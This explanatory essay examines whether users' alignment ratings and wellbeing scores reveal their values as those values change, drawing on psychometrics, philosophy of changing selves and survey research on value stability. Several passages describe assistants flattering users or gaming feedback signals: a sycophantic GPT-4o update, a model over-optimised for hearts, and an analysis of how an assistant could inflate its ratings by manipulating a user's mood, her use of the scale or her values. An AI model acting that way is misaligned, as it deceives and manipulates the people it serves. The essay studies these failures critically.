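# Users' alignment and wellbeing ratings as evidence of their values over time

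## Ratings, wellbeing scores and the values they are meant to show

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that build assistants, and the researchers who study them, often judge an assistant by what its users report. Some ask for an alignment rating, a user's score for how well the assistant's behaviour fitted what the user wants or values. Others ask for a wellbeing score, based on a person's answers to a questionnaire about how their life or mood is going. These scores are cheap to collect and easy to compare from month to month, and companies train new versions of their assistants on some of them. It is less clear how well they show what a person values, particularly when the person changes over those months and the assistant may have helped cause the change.

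Suppose a teacher uses an assistant to plan lessons and answer parents' emails. At the end of each month she rates, from 1 to 10, how well it has acted in line with what matters to her. She gives it 6 in March and 8 in April. The two ratings fit at least four explanations equally well. The assistant may have improved, as the company would probably conclude, perhaps because it stopped drafting the stiff, rule-quoting replies she disliked. Her values may have changed instead. After a hard term, she may care more about free evenings than about the wording of every email, so the same hurried drafts now suit her. She may also be using the scale differently after trying a colleague's much worse assistant, so that her 8 now means what her 6 used to mean (survey researchers call this a response shift). Or the assistant may have become sycophantic, praising her lesson plans more than they deserve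 while its work is no better.

### The scores in use

The simplest score is a thumbs up or down on a single reply. Users of Meta's chatbot can also press on a reply to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The hearts cluster in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, often where a conversation is ending warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, describes the same pattern in thumbs. Its users also tended to rate the final answer but not the clarifying questions before it, so a question got no credit even when it had made the answer possible.

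A rating from 1 to 7 or 1 to 10 requires a more considered judgment, usually on one question. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a longer measure with 13 statements, each offering five degrees of agreement. Eight statements concern whether the system seems to understand the user ("knows why I prefer a certain action"). The other five concern whether it acted against the user's wishes ("led me away from what I wanted"), and the researcher reverses their scores before averaging. Nobody has yet established a typical score, so a 3.8 is meaningful only in comparison with another score, such as the same user's score three months earlier.

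None of these instruments measures the user's values directly. Psychologists have separate questionnaires for that. One of the best known is Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which the teacher could fill in without thinking about her assistant. As *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes the revised version, respondents read 57 statements about a fictitious person of their own gender, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble that person. The averaged ratings give scores for 19 values. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested this version on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

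Wellbeing scales don't cover the assistant or the user's values. The WHO-5 (WHO, 2024), for example, has five statements about feelings such as being "calm and relaxed". People rate how often each statement applied to them in the last two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Multiplying the total by four gives a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing that deserves a closer look.

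### Evaluation and training

Companies use user scores in evaluation to compare one version of an assistant with another. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure, an A/B test: a small number of users receive the new version, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how they use the product. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that followed in live use, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is an impressive result, but it only shows that the model can forecast hearts.

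The other use is training. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then adjust it with human judgments. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common method, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r. Developers train it on thousands of these choices so that the replies people picked get higher numbers. In the standard formula, the predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), so equal numbers give 50% and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. No person needs to be involved from this point on, because training uses the reward model's scores as an approximation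 of people's judgments.

Developers can also train models on thumbs and hearts. Han and colleagues kept a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety and added hearts at a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. The higher weight brought 28% more hearts in a live test, along with a larger drop in the helpfulness score. When they optimized too hard for hearts, the model began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" OpenAI added thumbs to the reward for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. *CharacterFlywheel* describes using such signals only to help rank candidate replies, not training on them directly. That caution seems sensible, because misreading a rating in evaluation leads to one bad decision, whereas training on the rating reinforces whatever raised it, good or bad.

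### Values, preferences, satisfaction and wellbeing

Values are the lasting principles by which a person judges situations. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Most choices involve several values at once, so what a person chooses depends largely on which values matter most to them. According to Schwartz (2022), people rarely notice their values in everyday decisions until two cherished values conflict.

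A passing preference is a liking for one reply on one occasion, and it can be a misleading guide to values. Hegemann and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose user has always refused students extra time on a thesis. When a student asks for an extension after a family emergency, the assistant follows precedent and declines, but the user would have said yes. The assistant was right about every past choice but missed the user's concern for the student, which outweighed the rule in this case.

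Satisfaction, meaning contentment with the service received, is something else again, and so is wellbeing. Each of the four can move while the others stay put:

- The teacher wants three-line answers on a busy Monday and long ones on Sunday. Only her preference has moved, and the assistant obliges both times.
- It loses a worksheet she spent an hour on. Her satisfaction drops for a week, though her principles, tastes and general mood are as before.
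- A new baby next door keeps her awake, and her WHO-5 score falls from 68 to 40. She is as pleased with the assistant as ever.
- Over a year she comes to put family above promotion. She is no happier or unhappier, still likes short answers and has no complaint so far, but she would now object to an assistant that filled her evenings with work.

People's values do change. Schwartz describes people adapting their values to their circumstances, usually by giving more weight to what they can attain. For example, people whose jobs allow freedom of choice come to value self-direction more. Such changes probably take a while, so they are a more plausible explanation for ratings that drift over a year than for ratings that jump in a month.

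A stated preference is what a person says they want or favour, while a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. If the teacher asks for blunt criticism of her lesson plans but keeps requesting new versions until one flatters her, her stated and revealed preferences differ. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is hard to classify because the user is saying something with it, yet developers often log it as behaviour.

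Much research on aligning AI with human values does not make these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 such papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. They also classed 53% as treating values as static, but that figure is uncertain because pairs of readers agreed on the question only 51% of the time.

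### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same answer when the thing measured has not changed, and valid to the extent that it captures what it is said to measure. Researchers express reliability as a number from 0 to 1. They can estimate it by asking the same people again after a short interval (test–retest reliability) or by checking whether the items of one questionnaire agree with each other (internal consistency). For a Persian version of the WHO-5, tested on 498 students, *The Moderating Role of Social Support* cites a test–retest reliability of 0.82 and an internal consistency of 0.89. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, the PVQ's internal consistency ran from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for care of nature. A monthly rating on a single question has no items to compare, so researchers can estimate its reliability only by asking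 the question again after a short interval.

Unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly, even when the things behind them match perfectly. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the classical formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is a ceiling on the observed correlation. If an alignment rating has a reliability of 0.6 and a values questionnaire 0.7, the ceiling is √0.42, or about 0.65. If a study found a correlation of 0.45 between them, dividing by 0.65 gives a corrected correlation of 0.69, which is fairly strong. As Ellis warns, the correction needs an accurate reliability figure. Coefficient alpha, the most common estimate of internal consistency,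 generally runs low and so leads to over-correction. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the teacher fills in both on an evening when she is cheerful, her mood raises both scores, and the correlation can rise, even past the ceiling, for reasons unrelated to her values.

High reliability does not make a score valid. If a thousand users each had a favourite number and gave it every month whatever the assistant did, their ratings would have perfect retest reliability but carry no information about the assistant. Internal consistency can also mislead. Ellis describes a test in which half the items measure one trait and half measure an unrelated one. Alpha is 0.35 with four items and rises to a respectable 0.80 with twenty items of the same kinds, even though the test still mixes two separate traits.

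Evidence for validity has to come from outside the score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list several sources, including whether a measure agrees with related measures, stays distinct from unrelated ones and predicts what it should. Hegemann and colleagues provide some of this evidence for their scale. Scores rose with trust in the system and had little to do with a general fondness for technology. People who watched a self-driving car wait for oncoming traffic also scored its behaviour well above that of a car making a risky turn. But these were strangers judging a short video or a printed chat once. The researchers did not run a retest because, they argued, perceived alignment depends on the interaction and is not a fixed trait of the person. That is a fair point, but they could have shown the same video twice. Without some check of this kind, nobody knows how much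 the score varies when the same person rates the same thing again. Wallach and colleagues add that a measure valid in one setting may not be valid in another. Training is a new setting, and Hegemann and colleagues caution that a system trained to raise their score may learn only to appear understanding.

### The parts of a rating

A simple model shows where the four explanations of the teacher's 8 come in. Write her rating as

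S = a + bJ + m + e

Here J is her judgment of how well the assistant's behaviour fitted what she cares about. It depends on her values and on what she believes the assistant did. The term a is her general leniency in using the scale, and b is how many points her rating moves for each step in her judgment. The term m is her passing mood, and e is error, such as a slip of the finger. The table works through the case with e set to zero.

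| Month and explanation | a | b | J | m | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| April, better service | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| April, changed values | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| April, more lenient use of the scale | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| April, flattery that lifts her mood | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

A user's alignment and wellbeing ratings can rise because the assistant serves her better or because her values have changed, and the data look the same in both cases. Even a researcher who knew exactly how leniently she rates and what mood she was in could not tell which had happened without asking about her values or checking what the assistant did.

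An assistant can influence nearly everything that goes into a rating, and training that rewards high ratings gives it an incentive to do so. It can raise J honestly, by doing better work, but also by changing her beliefs about the work. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people judge a chatbot's account of their values, distinguishes perceived from actual alignment because a persuasive explanation may sway the user. Months of advice could also shift her values themselves. A remark that most people give an 8 when nothing has gone wrong would change a, and a suggestion that she keep the low numbers for real disasters would shrink b. Warm goodbyes can affect m. The assistant cannot push e in its favour, because e has no direction. Asking for ratings at hectic moments might make her answers more erratic, but not higher on average. Averaging over many users cancels e but not the assistant's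 influence where it pushes all their ratings the same way, so a larger sample makes the average more precise without showing why it rose.

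## Whose verdict counts when values change

A person can rate the same work differently at different times because her values have changed, even if she uses the scale the same way throughout and nobody has flattered her. Say the teacher adopts a child. In the year before, the assistant helped her take on a drama club, a curriculum committee and a lot of evening marking, and she rated its work 9. A year after the adoption, she reads through the same record and rates the work 4, because she now thinks those evenings were badly spent.

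The two ratings are consistent as a description of her, since the 9 shows what she valued then and the 4 shows what she values now. They conflict when somebody has to act on them, such as a company deciding whether the assistant served her well. Whoever acts on them must give one rating priority or find some way to combine them. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem about choosing (should she adopt, if adopting will change what she wants?), but their proposals for whose verdict should decide apply to ratings fairly easily.

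### The present self and the earlier self

The simplest answer is to ask her now. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives the intuition behind this, which is that the goals we use to judge a person's life should not be completely alien to that person's own. If she no longer cares about committees, it seems odd to judge her life by them.

A user's present verdict can change within minutes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021) gives an example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. At 1pm he wants to spend five minutes on social media, and would rather not log on at all than spend thirty. At 1:05, after logging on, he wants to spend the thirty. By 1:31 he has returned to his original view. A rating collected at 1:05 would reflect only his temporary preference for the long session. Verdicts can also change without a trigger like logging on, since people asked the same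 moral question twice do not always give the same answer.

One reply is that temptation hides a person's values without changing them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends this view with the case of Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill is still an atheist at heart, and that fear is keeping him from acting on his values. Brenda converts after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, has a car accident on the way home and calls for a priest as she dies. Her values have changed. The distinction is persuasive, but applying it requires knowing the person's story. If the teacher gives her 4 after a night up with a sick child, the rating alone does not show whether she is more like Bill or Brenda.

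Philosophers disagree about whether the earlier self has any authority. Richard Brandt, arguing against a version of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's desires, thought it strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees. He imagines Blandine, who spent years practising music and studying hard to support a career in it, then suddenly lost interest and wanted to do physics. She has her university place because of her earlier self's sacrifices, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give that self's hopes some weight, just as a granddaughter may give weight to the wishes of a grandmother who gave up her own interests to teach her.

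That is a modest conclusion. Giving the earlier self full authority would be hard to accept, because the teacher could then never revise her priorities in a way that counted. But her earlier verdict does have one advantage as evidence, because she gave it before any later influence the assistant had on her.

### Hindsight and transformative experience

The later self has lived through what the earlier one could only imagine. L. A. Paul has argued that for some experiences imagination is no use at all. She starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what it is like to see red only when she sees it. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015), Paul puts people without children in the same position. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

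- To choose rationally, a person needs at least an approximate value for each outcome.
- For someone deciding on personal grounds, the value of having a child depends largely on what it will be like for her.
- Nothing she has experienced so far is similar enough to tell her what it will be like.
- So she cannot assign even an approximate value, and choosing by imagining parenthood is not rational, whether she decides for or against.

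Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because people learn something from it that they can learn only through experience. It is also personally transformative if it replaces their core preferences, as having a child often does. She writes about biological parents but believes a version of the argument applies to adoption.

*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that people can estimate the value of such experiences, and that big decisions are hard for more familiar reasons. A blog post, *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), also argues that deciding to have a child can be rational. People could make the estimate by treating their own future values as another uncertain fact. After talking to parents who resemble her, the teacher might put a 70% chance on loving the life and 30% on finding it draining, and weigh the two. Paul answers that a choice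 based on statistics about other people is no longer authentically one's own.

The replies seem right about rational choice, since people often act sensibly on second-hand evidence. But Paul's point still matters for ratings. If a researcher asks the teacher, before she has children, how she would rate life as a parent, her answer is a forecast based largely on other people's lives, and it deserves less trust than her rating of something she already knows.

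This does not mean that hindsight should decide. Pettigrew gives the case of Deborah, who has a virus that makes any child she conceives now very likely to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she did not wait, but her future gladness is a bad reason to go ahead.

Pettigrew argues that a person looking back on a choice makes the wrong comparison, because she judges both options by the values that one of them gave her. He thinks we should instead compare how much she would value each life while living it. He illustrates this with two pills. One makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and comes with the sorbet. The other makes him hate both, the chocolate slightly less, and comes with the chocolate. After the first pill he wishes he had the other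 dessert, and after the second he is glad he doesn't, yet the first dinner is obviously better. A side-by-side choice between two chatbot replies has a similar limitation, because it records which reply the user prefers but not how much she values either one.

### A weighted combination

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as something like a committee of past, present and future selves, and to average their values with weights. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, works through two versions of the adoption. In the first, the teacher (to put her in his example) values a life without a child at 12 and a life as a parent at 8. If she adopts, she will come to value parenthood at 128. If she doesn't, her values will stay put. Suppose she gives her present self three times the weight of her future self:

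parent: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

no child: ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 12 = 12

On these numbers she should adopt, although she currently prefers not to. In the unhappy version, she starts out valuing parenthood at 128 and life without a child at 120, but as a parent she would value them at only 12 and 8. The weighted scores are now 99 for parenthood and 120 for no child, so she should not adopt. This is a better answer than either self would give alone, because both prefer parenthood even though she would come to value her life as a parent very little.

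The method's weak point is that averaging her ratings requires a scale that means the same thing before and after she becomes a parent, and a response shift would change what the scale means. In the happy version, the exact weights hardly matter, because parenthood wins as long as the future self has more than a thirtieth of the weight. The result is much more sensitive to the future self's rating of 128. If new parents simply use bigger numbers, and that rating would be 20 on her old scale, parenthood scores 11 and loses. In the score equation, a change in her leniency (a) or in the size of her steps (b) would be mistaken for a change in values.

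Pettigrew thinks a person owes some weight to every self whose values are not morally abhorrent, and perhaps more to those who made sacrifices or will bear the consequences. Beyond that, she may choose the weights herself, though he grants that many people never have. *Well-Being and Time* argues that we cannot generally infer the value of a life from the amount of momentary wellbeing in it. This is less of a problem for Pettigrew, whose selves each judge the whole life, than for a researcher who judges a year by averaging twelve monthly wellbeing scores.

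### A better-placed judge

Other philosophers defer to an improved version of the person. On a full-information account, what is good for the teacher is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and what each option would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Peter Railton and James Griffin among the account's many supporters. In Railton's version, what is good for her is what her informed self would want her actual, less informed self to want. Sobel's example of a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart shows the account's appeal. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that getting what she wants would do her no good.

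The philosopher David Enoch objects that making desires better informed needs a justification. We replace the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to track. If a person's desires create her good, better-informed desires have nothing to track, so why improve them? Sobel replies that information lets a desire respond to what the option is really like. Someone choosing a favourite ice cream cleans her palate between flavours to taste each one properly, even if there is no correct flavour to choose.

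Sobel nevertheless rejected the account as unworkable in an earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994). He argued that no one can take in all the lives to be compared from a single viewpoint. Suppose the informed teacher lives one life and then the other. After twenty years as a parent, she would experience the childless life as a loss, but someone who had never had a child would not. Suppose instead that she forgets the first life before starting the second, and recovers all her memories at the end. She now has a verdict from inside each life, but the two may conflict, so she still needs a way to weigh them.

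The usual reply is to set a lower standard for the judge. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum outline of the dispute, collects several such replies, including the suggestion that a judge may be accurate enough without being perfectly precise, as people are about ice cream. That seems fair for small questions. For example, a teacher who has seen both a blunt and a gentle version of the same feedback can tell us a lot about which she wants. The reply helps much less with parenthood, because learning what it is like to be a parent changes the person judging.

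Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) suggests looking instead at what a person wants to want. An addict may crave a drug and wish she didn't, and the craving then seems less her own than the wish. If the teacher wished she cared more about family while she was still devoted to her committees, that would be a good reason to trust her later rating of 4. Pettigrew points out two difficulties. Higher-order wishes tend to change along with ordinary ones, so the earlier teacher may endorse her ambition and the later teacher her devotion to family. It is also unclear why the higher-order wish should take precedence, since she could resolve the conflict just as well by dropping that wish.

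### Preferences that adapt to the options

Values can change because of a lack of options as well as a new experience. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preference" for what results when people stop wanting what they cannot have, through a process they are not aware of. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want attainable things. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried that people in lasting poverty or under domination may lower their hopes to fit their circumstances, and then report being fairly content. They therefore wanted to judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, as well as by what they report.

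Donald Bruckner answered in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational. Suppose the teacher wanted to become a head teacher, finds that the hours are impossible with a small child, and gradually loses interest in that role. She may have adjusted well to her life. For Bruckner, a preference is worth acting on if the person reflects on it and stands by it. This test protects people from outsiders who think they know better, but the narrow circumstances that shaped the preference can also shape the reflection. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* describes the resulting problem for theorists, who have to sort flawed attitudes from sound ones while leaving the individual with ultimate authority.

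Schwartz's observation that people give more weight to values they can attain is consistent with both explanations. The same is true of satisfaction with an assistant. A user who has learned not to expect honest criticism from an assistant may stop missing it and give higher ratings.

### Mistakes about feelings and mistakes about values

All the candidates so far assume that a person can at least report her own state correctly. Daniel Haybron argued in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007) that people can be seriously wrong about their moods, present as well as past. A mood can affect a person's whole experience without her noticing it, much as people stop noticing a fan until somebody turns it off. The teacher may sincerely tick "calm" every fortnight through a tense winter, then realise in the first week of the holidays how strained she had been.

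Defenders of first-person authority can fairly reply that no instrument measures happiness directly, and that researchers learned to trust signs such as poor sleep or stress hormones partly because they matched what people said. Using those signs to overrule the teacher therefore sets other people's reports against hers. Also, if the question is how satisfied she is with her life, her considered judgment is a large part of the answer. The philosopher L. W. Sumner accordingly gave such judgments authority so long as they were informed and autonomous. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Haybron's case is strongest for background moods and the opposing case is strongest for overall satisfaction, and wellbeing questionnaires cover both.

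A mistake about a value is different, because the teacher could make it while knowing exactly how she feels. She could be wrong that she values candour if she resents every honest comment and would give up very little to get one. To correct this, she would have to notice what she does when candour is hard on her and which reasons move her, and closer attention to her mood would not help. Even if she does value candour, somebody may still argue that she shouldn't, or should value it less, and no measurement of her will settle that moral disagreement. A high wellbeing score can't show whether she values candour or whether she should, because she may feel wonderful while neglecting what matters most to her.

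### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If no single self's verdict is final, it matters how the later values came about. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein faced this question over "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, such as listing healthy dishes first on a menu. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is acceptable if the person, well informed and thinking clearly, would be glad of it afterwards.

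Paul and Sunstein themselves found the problem with this test, and Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* illustrates it. A government wants a man who is firmly opposed to adoption to adopt. It uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and he gives in. Over the following months he comes to love the child. When he learns what the government did, he is glad, because without it he would never have had the most important thing in his life, so the nudge passes the test.

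A person who was manipulated into new values may be sincerely glad of the change, but he is judging the manipulation by the values it gave him. We should therefore expect people to endorse the result later both after good advice and after successful manipulation. If nine in ten people would endorse it in either case, a person's endorsement is no evidence of which one happened, and other evidence is needed.

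Asking beforehand as well improves the test, but it can still fail, because the unhappy parent would approve both before and after. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* repairs the test by using weighted values at both times. On his numbers, though, the repaired test permits the government to nudge the happy parent into adopting, by 38 to 12. The result is the same whether the government uses leaflets or subliminal messages, so an adequate test has to take the method into account.

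The first consideration is whether the person's values changed in response to reasons. Visiting adoptive families gives the teacher reasons to weigh, while a daily remark about lonely colleagues wears her down. Awareness also matters, because an influence is suspect if it would stop working once she noticed it. Consent can sometimes make up for missing reasons. Pettigrew describes Giang, a very serious man who wishes he valued frivolity slightly more and considers spending time with a friend who strikes a better balance, so that he picks up some of her attitude. His values would change without any argument, but he knows what would be happening and wants it.

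None of these conditions is always necessary. Bereavement and illness change people's values without their consent, and nobody has wronged them. Consent is also limited, as Paul pointed out, because a person cannot fully know what she is agreeing to become. The conditions matter most when someone else stands to gain from the change, as a company does when its assistant makes users easier to please. Later endorsement still matters, because someone who does not endorse a change afterward has a serious complaint, but it needs support from facts about what happened before the endorsement.

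### What this asks of an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply these arguments to AI. They suggest that when a user's preferences change because she has learned something, an assistant can aim for what she would want if she were better informed. This doesn't work when her values themselves change, because her new preferences are no more informed than the old ones. An assistant that serves her current preferences risks manipulating them, and combining the preferences of her selves over time again requires deciding how much weight to give each self.

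They propose aiming at the ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to work out together. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user values, help her make hard choices without making them for her, and let her values develop without manipulating them. With the teacher, it would explain what adoption involves and leave the decision to her. The proposal sensibly moves attention from the user's verdict to the assistant's conduct. But it relies on a distinction between acceptable change and manipulation, which they acknowledge is difficult to draw.

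Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to put limits on influence into mathematical form. They present five constraints, one of which is reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole history of the interaction, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, D is how dissatisfied she is with that history under those preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. This is the hindsight test, and the government's adoption campaign would pass if it were the only test.

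The other constraints partly make up for this. One limits how far and how fast the assistant may move a person's preferences compared with a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention. The teacher's new love of family evenings would mostly not count against the assistant, because the child would have produced it anyway. Another requires that the factual errors behind her preferences not be expected to grow. Of the remaining two, one limits conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments, and the other keeps her options open when her preferences are uncertain.

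The limit on influence is the most useful addition, but it restricts the amount of change, not the means. Slow manipulation could stay within the limit, while an honest argument that changed her mind overnight might exceed it. The limit also needs a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran note that the right one varies. In education, for example, it might be a human tutor. They leave open how to measure any of these quantities and accept that the framework needs further moral commitments about which changes count as improvements. The same need arises in Carroll and colleagues' comparison of eight formal notions of alignment under changing preferences.

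## Survey research on how people report their wellbeing and values

Psychologists and economists have spent decades asking large samples of people how satisfied they are with their lives and what they value, and testing how far to trust the answers. Almost all of this research concerns people's lives, jobs and health, so it applies to alignment ratings only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because a monthly rating from 1 to 10 has the same form as a standard life-satisfaction question. The findings also suggest rough sizes for the terms of the score equation, S = a + bJ + m + e.

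### Wellbeing scores a few weeks apart

In *The reliability of subjective well-being measures* (2008), Alan Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The women answered a general question about life satisfaction and reported how they had felt during each activity of a recent day. Krueger and Schkade used these reports to calculate net affect, which is pleasant feelings minus unpleasant ones, weighted by how long each activity lasted. Results from the two interviews correlated at 0.64 for net affect and 0.59 for life satisfaction. The lower correlation for life satisfaction is a little surprising, since a person's life as a whole ought to change less in two weeks than their feelings vary from day to day.

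*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports somewhat higher figures from interviews an average of 26.6 days apart. Single questions about life as a whole had retest correlations of around 0.67. The correlation for the Satisfaction With Life Scale was higher, at about 0.80, because the scale combines five statements and the errors on each partly cancel out.

A correlation of 0.67 sounds respectable, but it leaves room for a lot of movement in one person's answers. If scores across people have a standard deviation of s and the measure has a reliability of r, the typical change caused by error alone is

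s × √(2 × (1 − r))

With s at 1.5 points, a realistic figure for life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, this comes to about 1.2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly one person in ten will have a rating that rises or falls by two points or more when nothing has changed. The teacher's rise from 6 to 8 could therefore be chance, though that would be fairly unusual. When a company averages the ratings of ten thousand users, the same error shrinks to about a hundredth of a point, which is too small to matter.

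### Values over years

Researchers have followed people's values for much longer, usually with Schwartz's questionnaires. Their headline figure is often rank-order stability, which is high when the people who scored above others on a value still do so years later. It is easy to mistake this for evidence that individuals stay the same. Suppose three teachers rate how much they value family and career, from 1 to 6, and do so again five years later:

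| Teacher | Family, first year | Family, five years later | Career, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Beth | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Rank-order stability is a perfect 1 for both values because Carla still scores highest and Ana lowest. Yet all three women, who used to rate family below career, now rate it above. A researcher can detect this change only by comparing each woman's earlier ordering of her values with her later one, which gives a separate correlation for each person (profile stability).

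Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, measured both rank-order stability and stability within individuals. They gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties on three occasions, four years apart. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Within individuals, the correlation was above 0.45 for three quarters of the group in the first period and above 0.61 in the second. So a quarter of them had noticeably reordered their values in the first four years, or at least answered as if they had. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities highly stable. The exception was conservation values (security, conformity and tradition),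 whose stability among women peaked at age 50 and then declined.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) is the longest of these studies to report both kinds of stability. It followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands from 2008 to 2020. Rank-order stability over the twelve years averaged only 0.44. Profile stability averaged 0.61 but varied widely. A quarter of people were below 0.47, and one person's correlation was −0.97, almost a complete reversal. Millennials averaged 0.48 and baby boomers 0.64.

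Some of that apparent change must be measurement error, and the Dutch data let us estimate how much. Rank-order stability was 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and also 0.53 between 2017 and 2020, a gap three times as long. If values changed quickly, stability would have been lower over the longer gap. If we treat 0.53 as the questionnaire's reliability and apply Spearman's correction for unreliable measures, the twelve-year figure rises from 0.44 to about 0.83. This estimate is rough, and it is too high if some people's values did change in the first year. Still, it suggests that most people kept about the same rank relative to others for over a decade.

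When people's values change, they tend to change in a common direction. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one with 18 years of data on the values of 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers, and one with 26 years of data on 19,566 people from the general population. It found that all the broad groups of values kept changing until age 40, contrary to a widespread view that values settle in early adulthood. Concern for others and for security and tradition grew with age, while the pursuit of success and power declined. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 adult samples, found that changes were mostly small, even through major life transitions. Parenthood does seem to have some effect. Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018) reported that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values.

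These figures support the view that changed values seldom explain a jump in a single month. But Schwartz's questionnaires measure very broad principles. In a single hard term, the teacher could start to care more or less about free evenings compared with well-worded emails while her benevolence score stayed the same. The review also mentions early experiments in which deliberate interventions changed people's values, so figures for ordinary ageing are an unreliable guide to how fast daily influence from an assistant might change them.

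### Mood and the weather

Mood may also cause scores to change. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore argued that people asked about their lives as a whole judge them partly by how they feel at that moment. In their first experiment, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, to put them in the matching mood, and then judged their lives. Schwarz and Clore also offered some of them a different explanation for how they felt. They reasoned that people who treat mood as evidence about their lives should discount it once they can attribute it to something else. If a sad memory instead affects judgments by bringing other sad facts to mind, the alternative explanation should make no difference. Schwarz and Clore later wrote that they had deliberately chosen vivid memories to give this rival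 account its best chance.

The follow-up experiment became one of the most cited in social psychology. A research assistant telephoned students at the University of Illinois either on the first sunny days of spring after a long grey spell or on rainy days during a spell of low cloud. Students called on rainy days reported being less satisfied with their lives, but only if the caller had not drawn attention to the weather. The study had 84 participants, and the difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale.

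That effect is implausibly large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, compares it with a gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed. Simonsohn also points to much larger studies. One matched weather records to about 90,000 answers in an Australian household survey, and Simonsohn interprets its result as basically zero effect. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no effect among a million Americans, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

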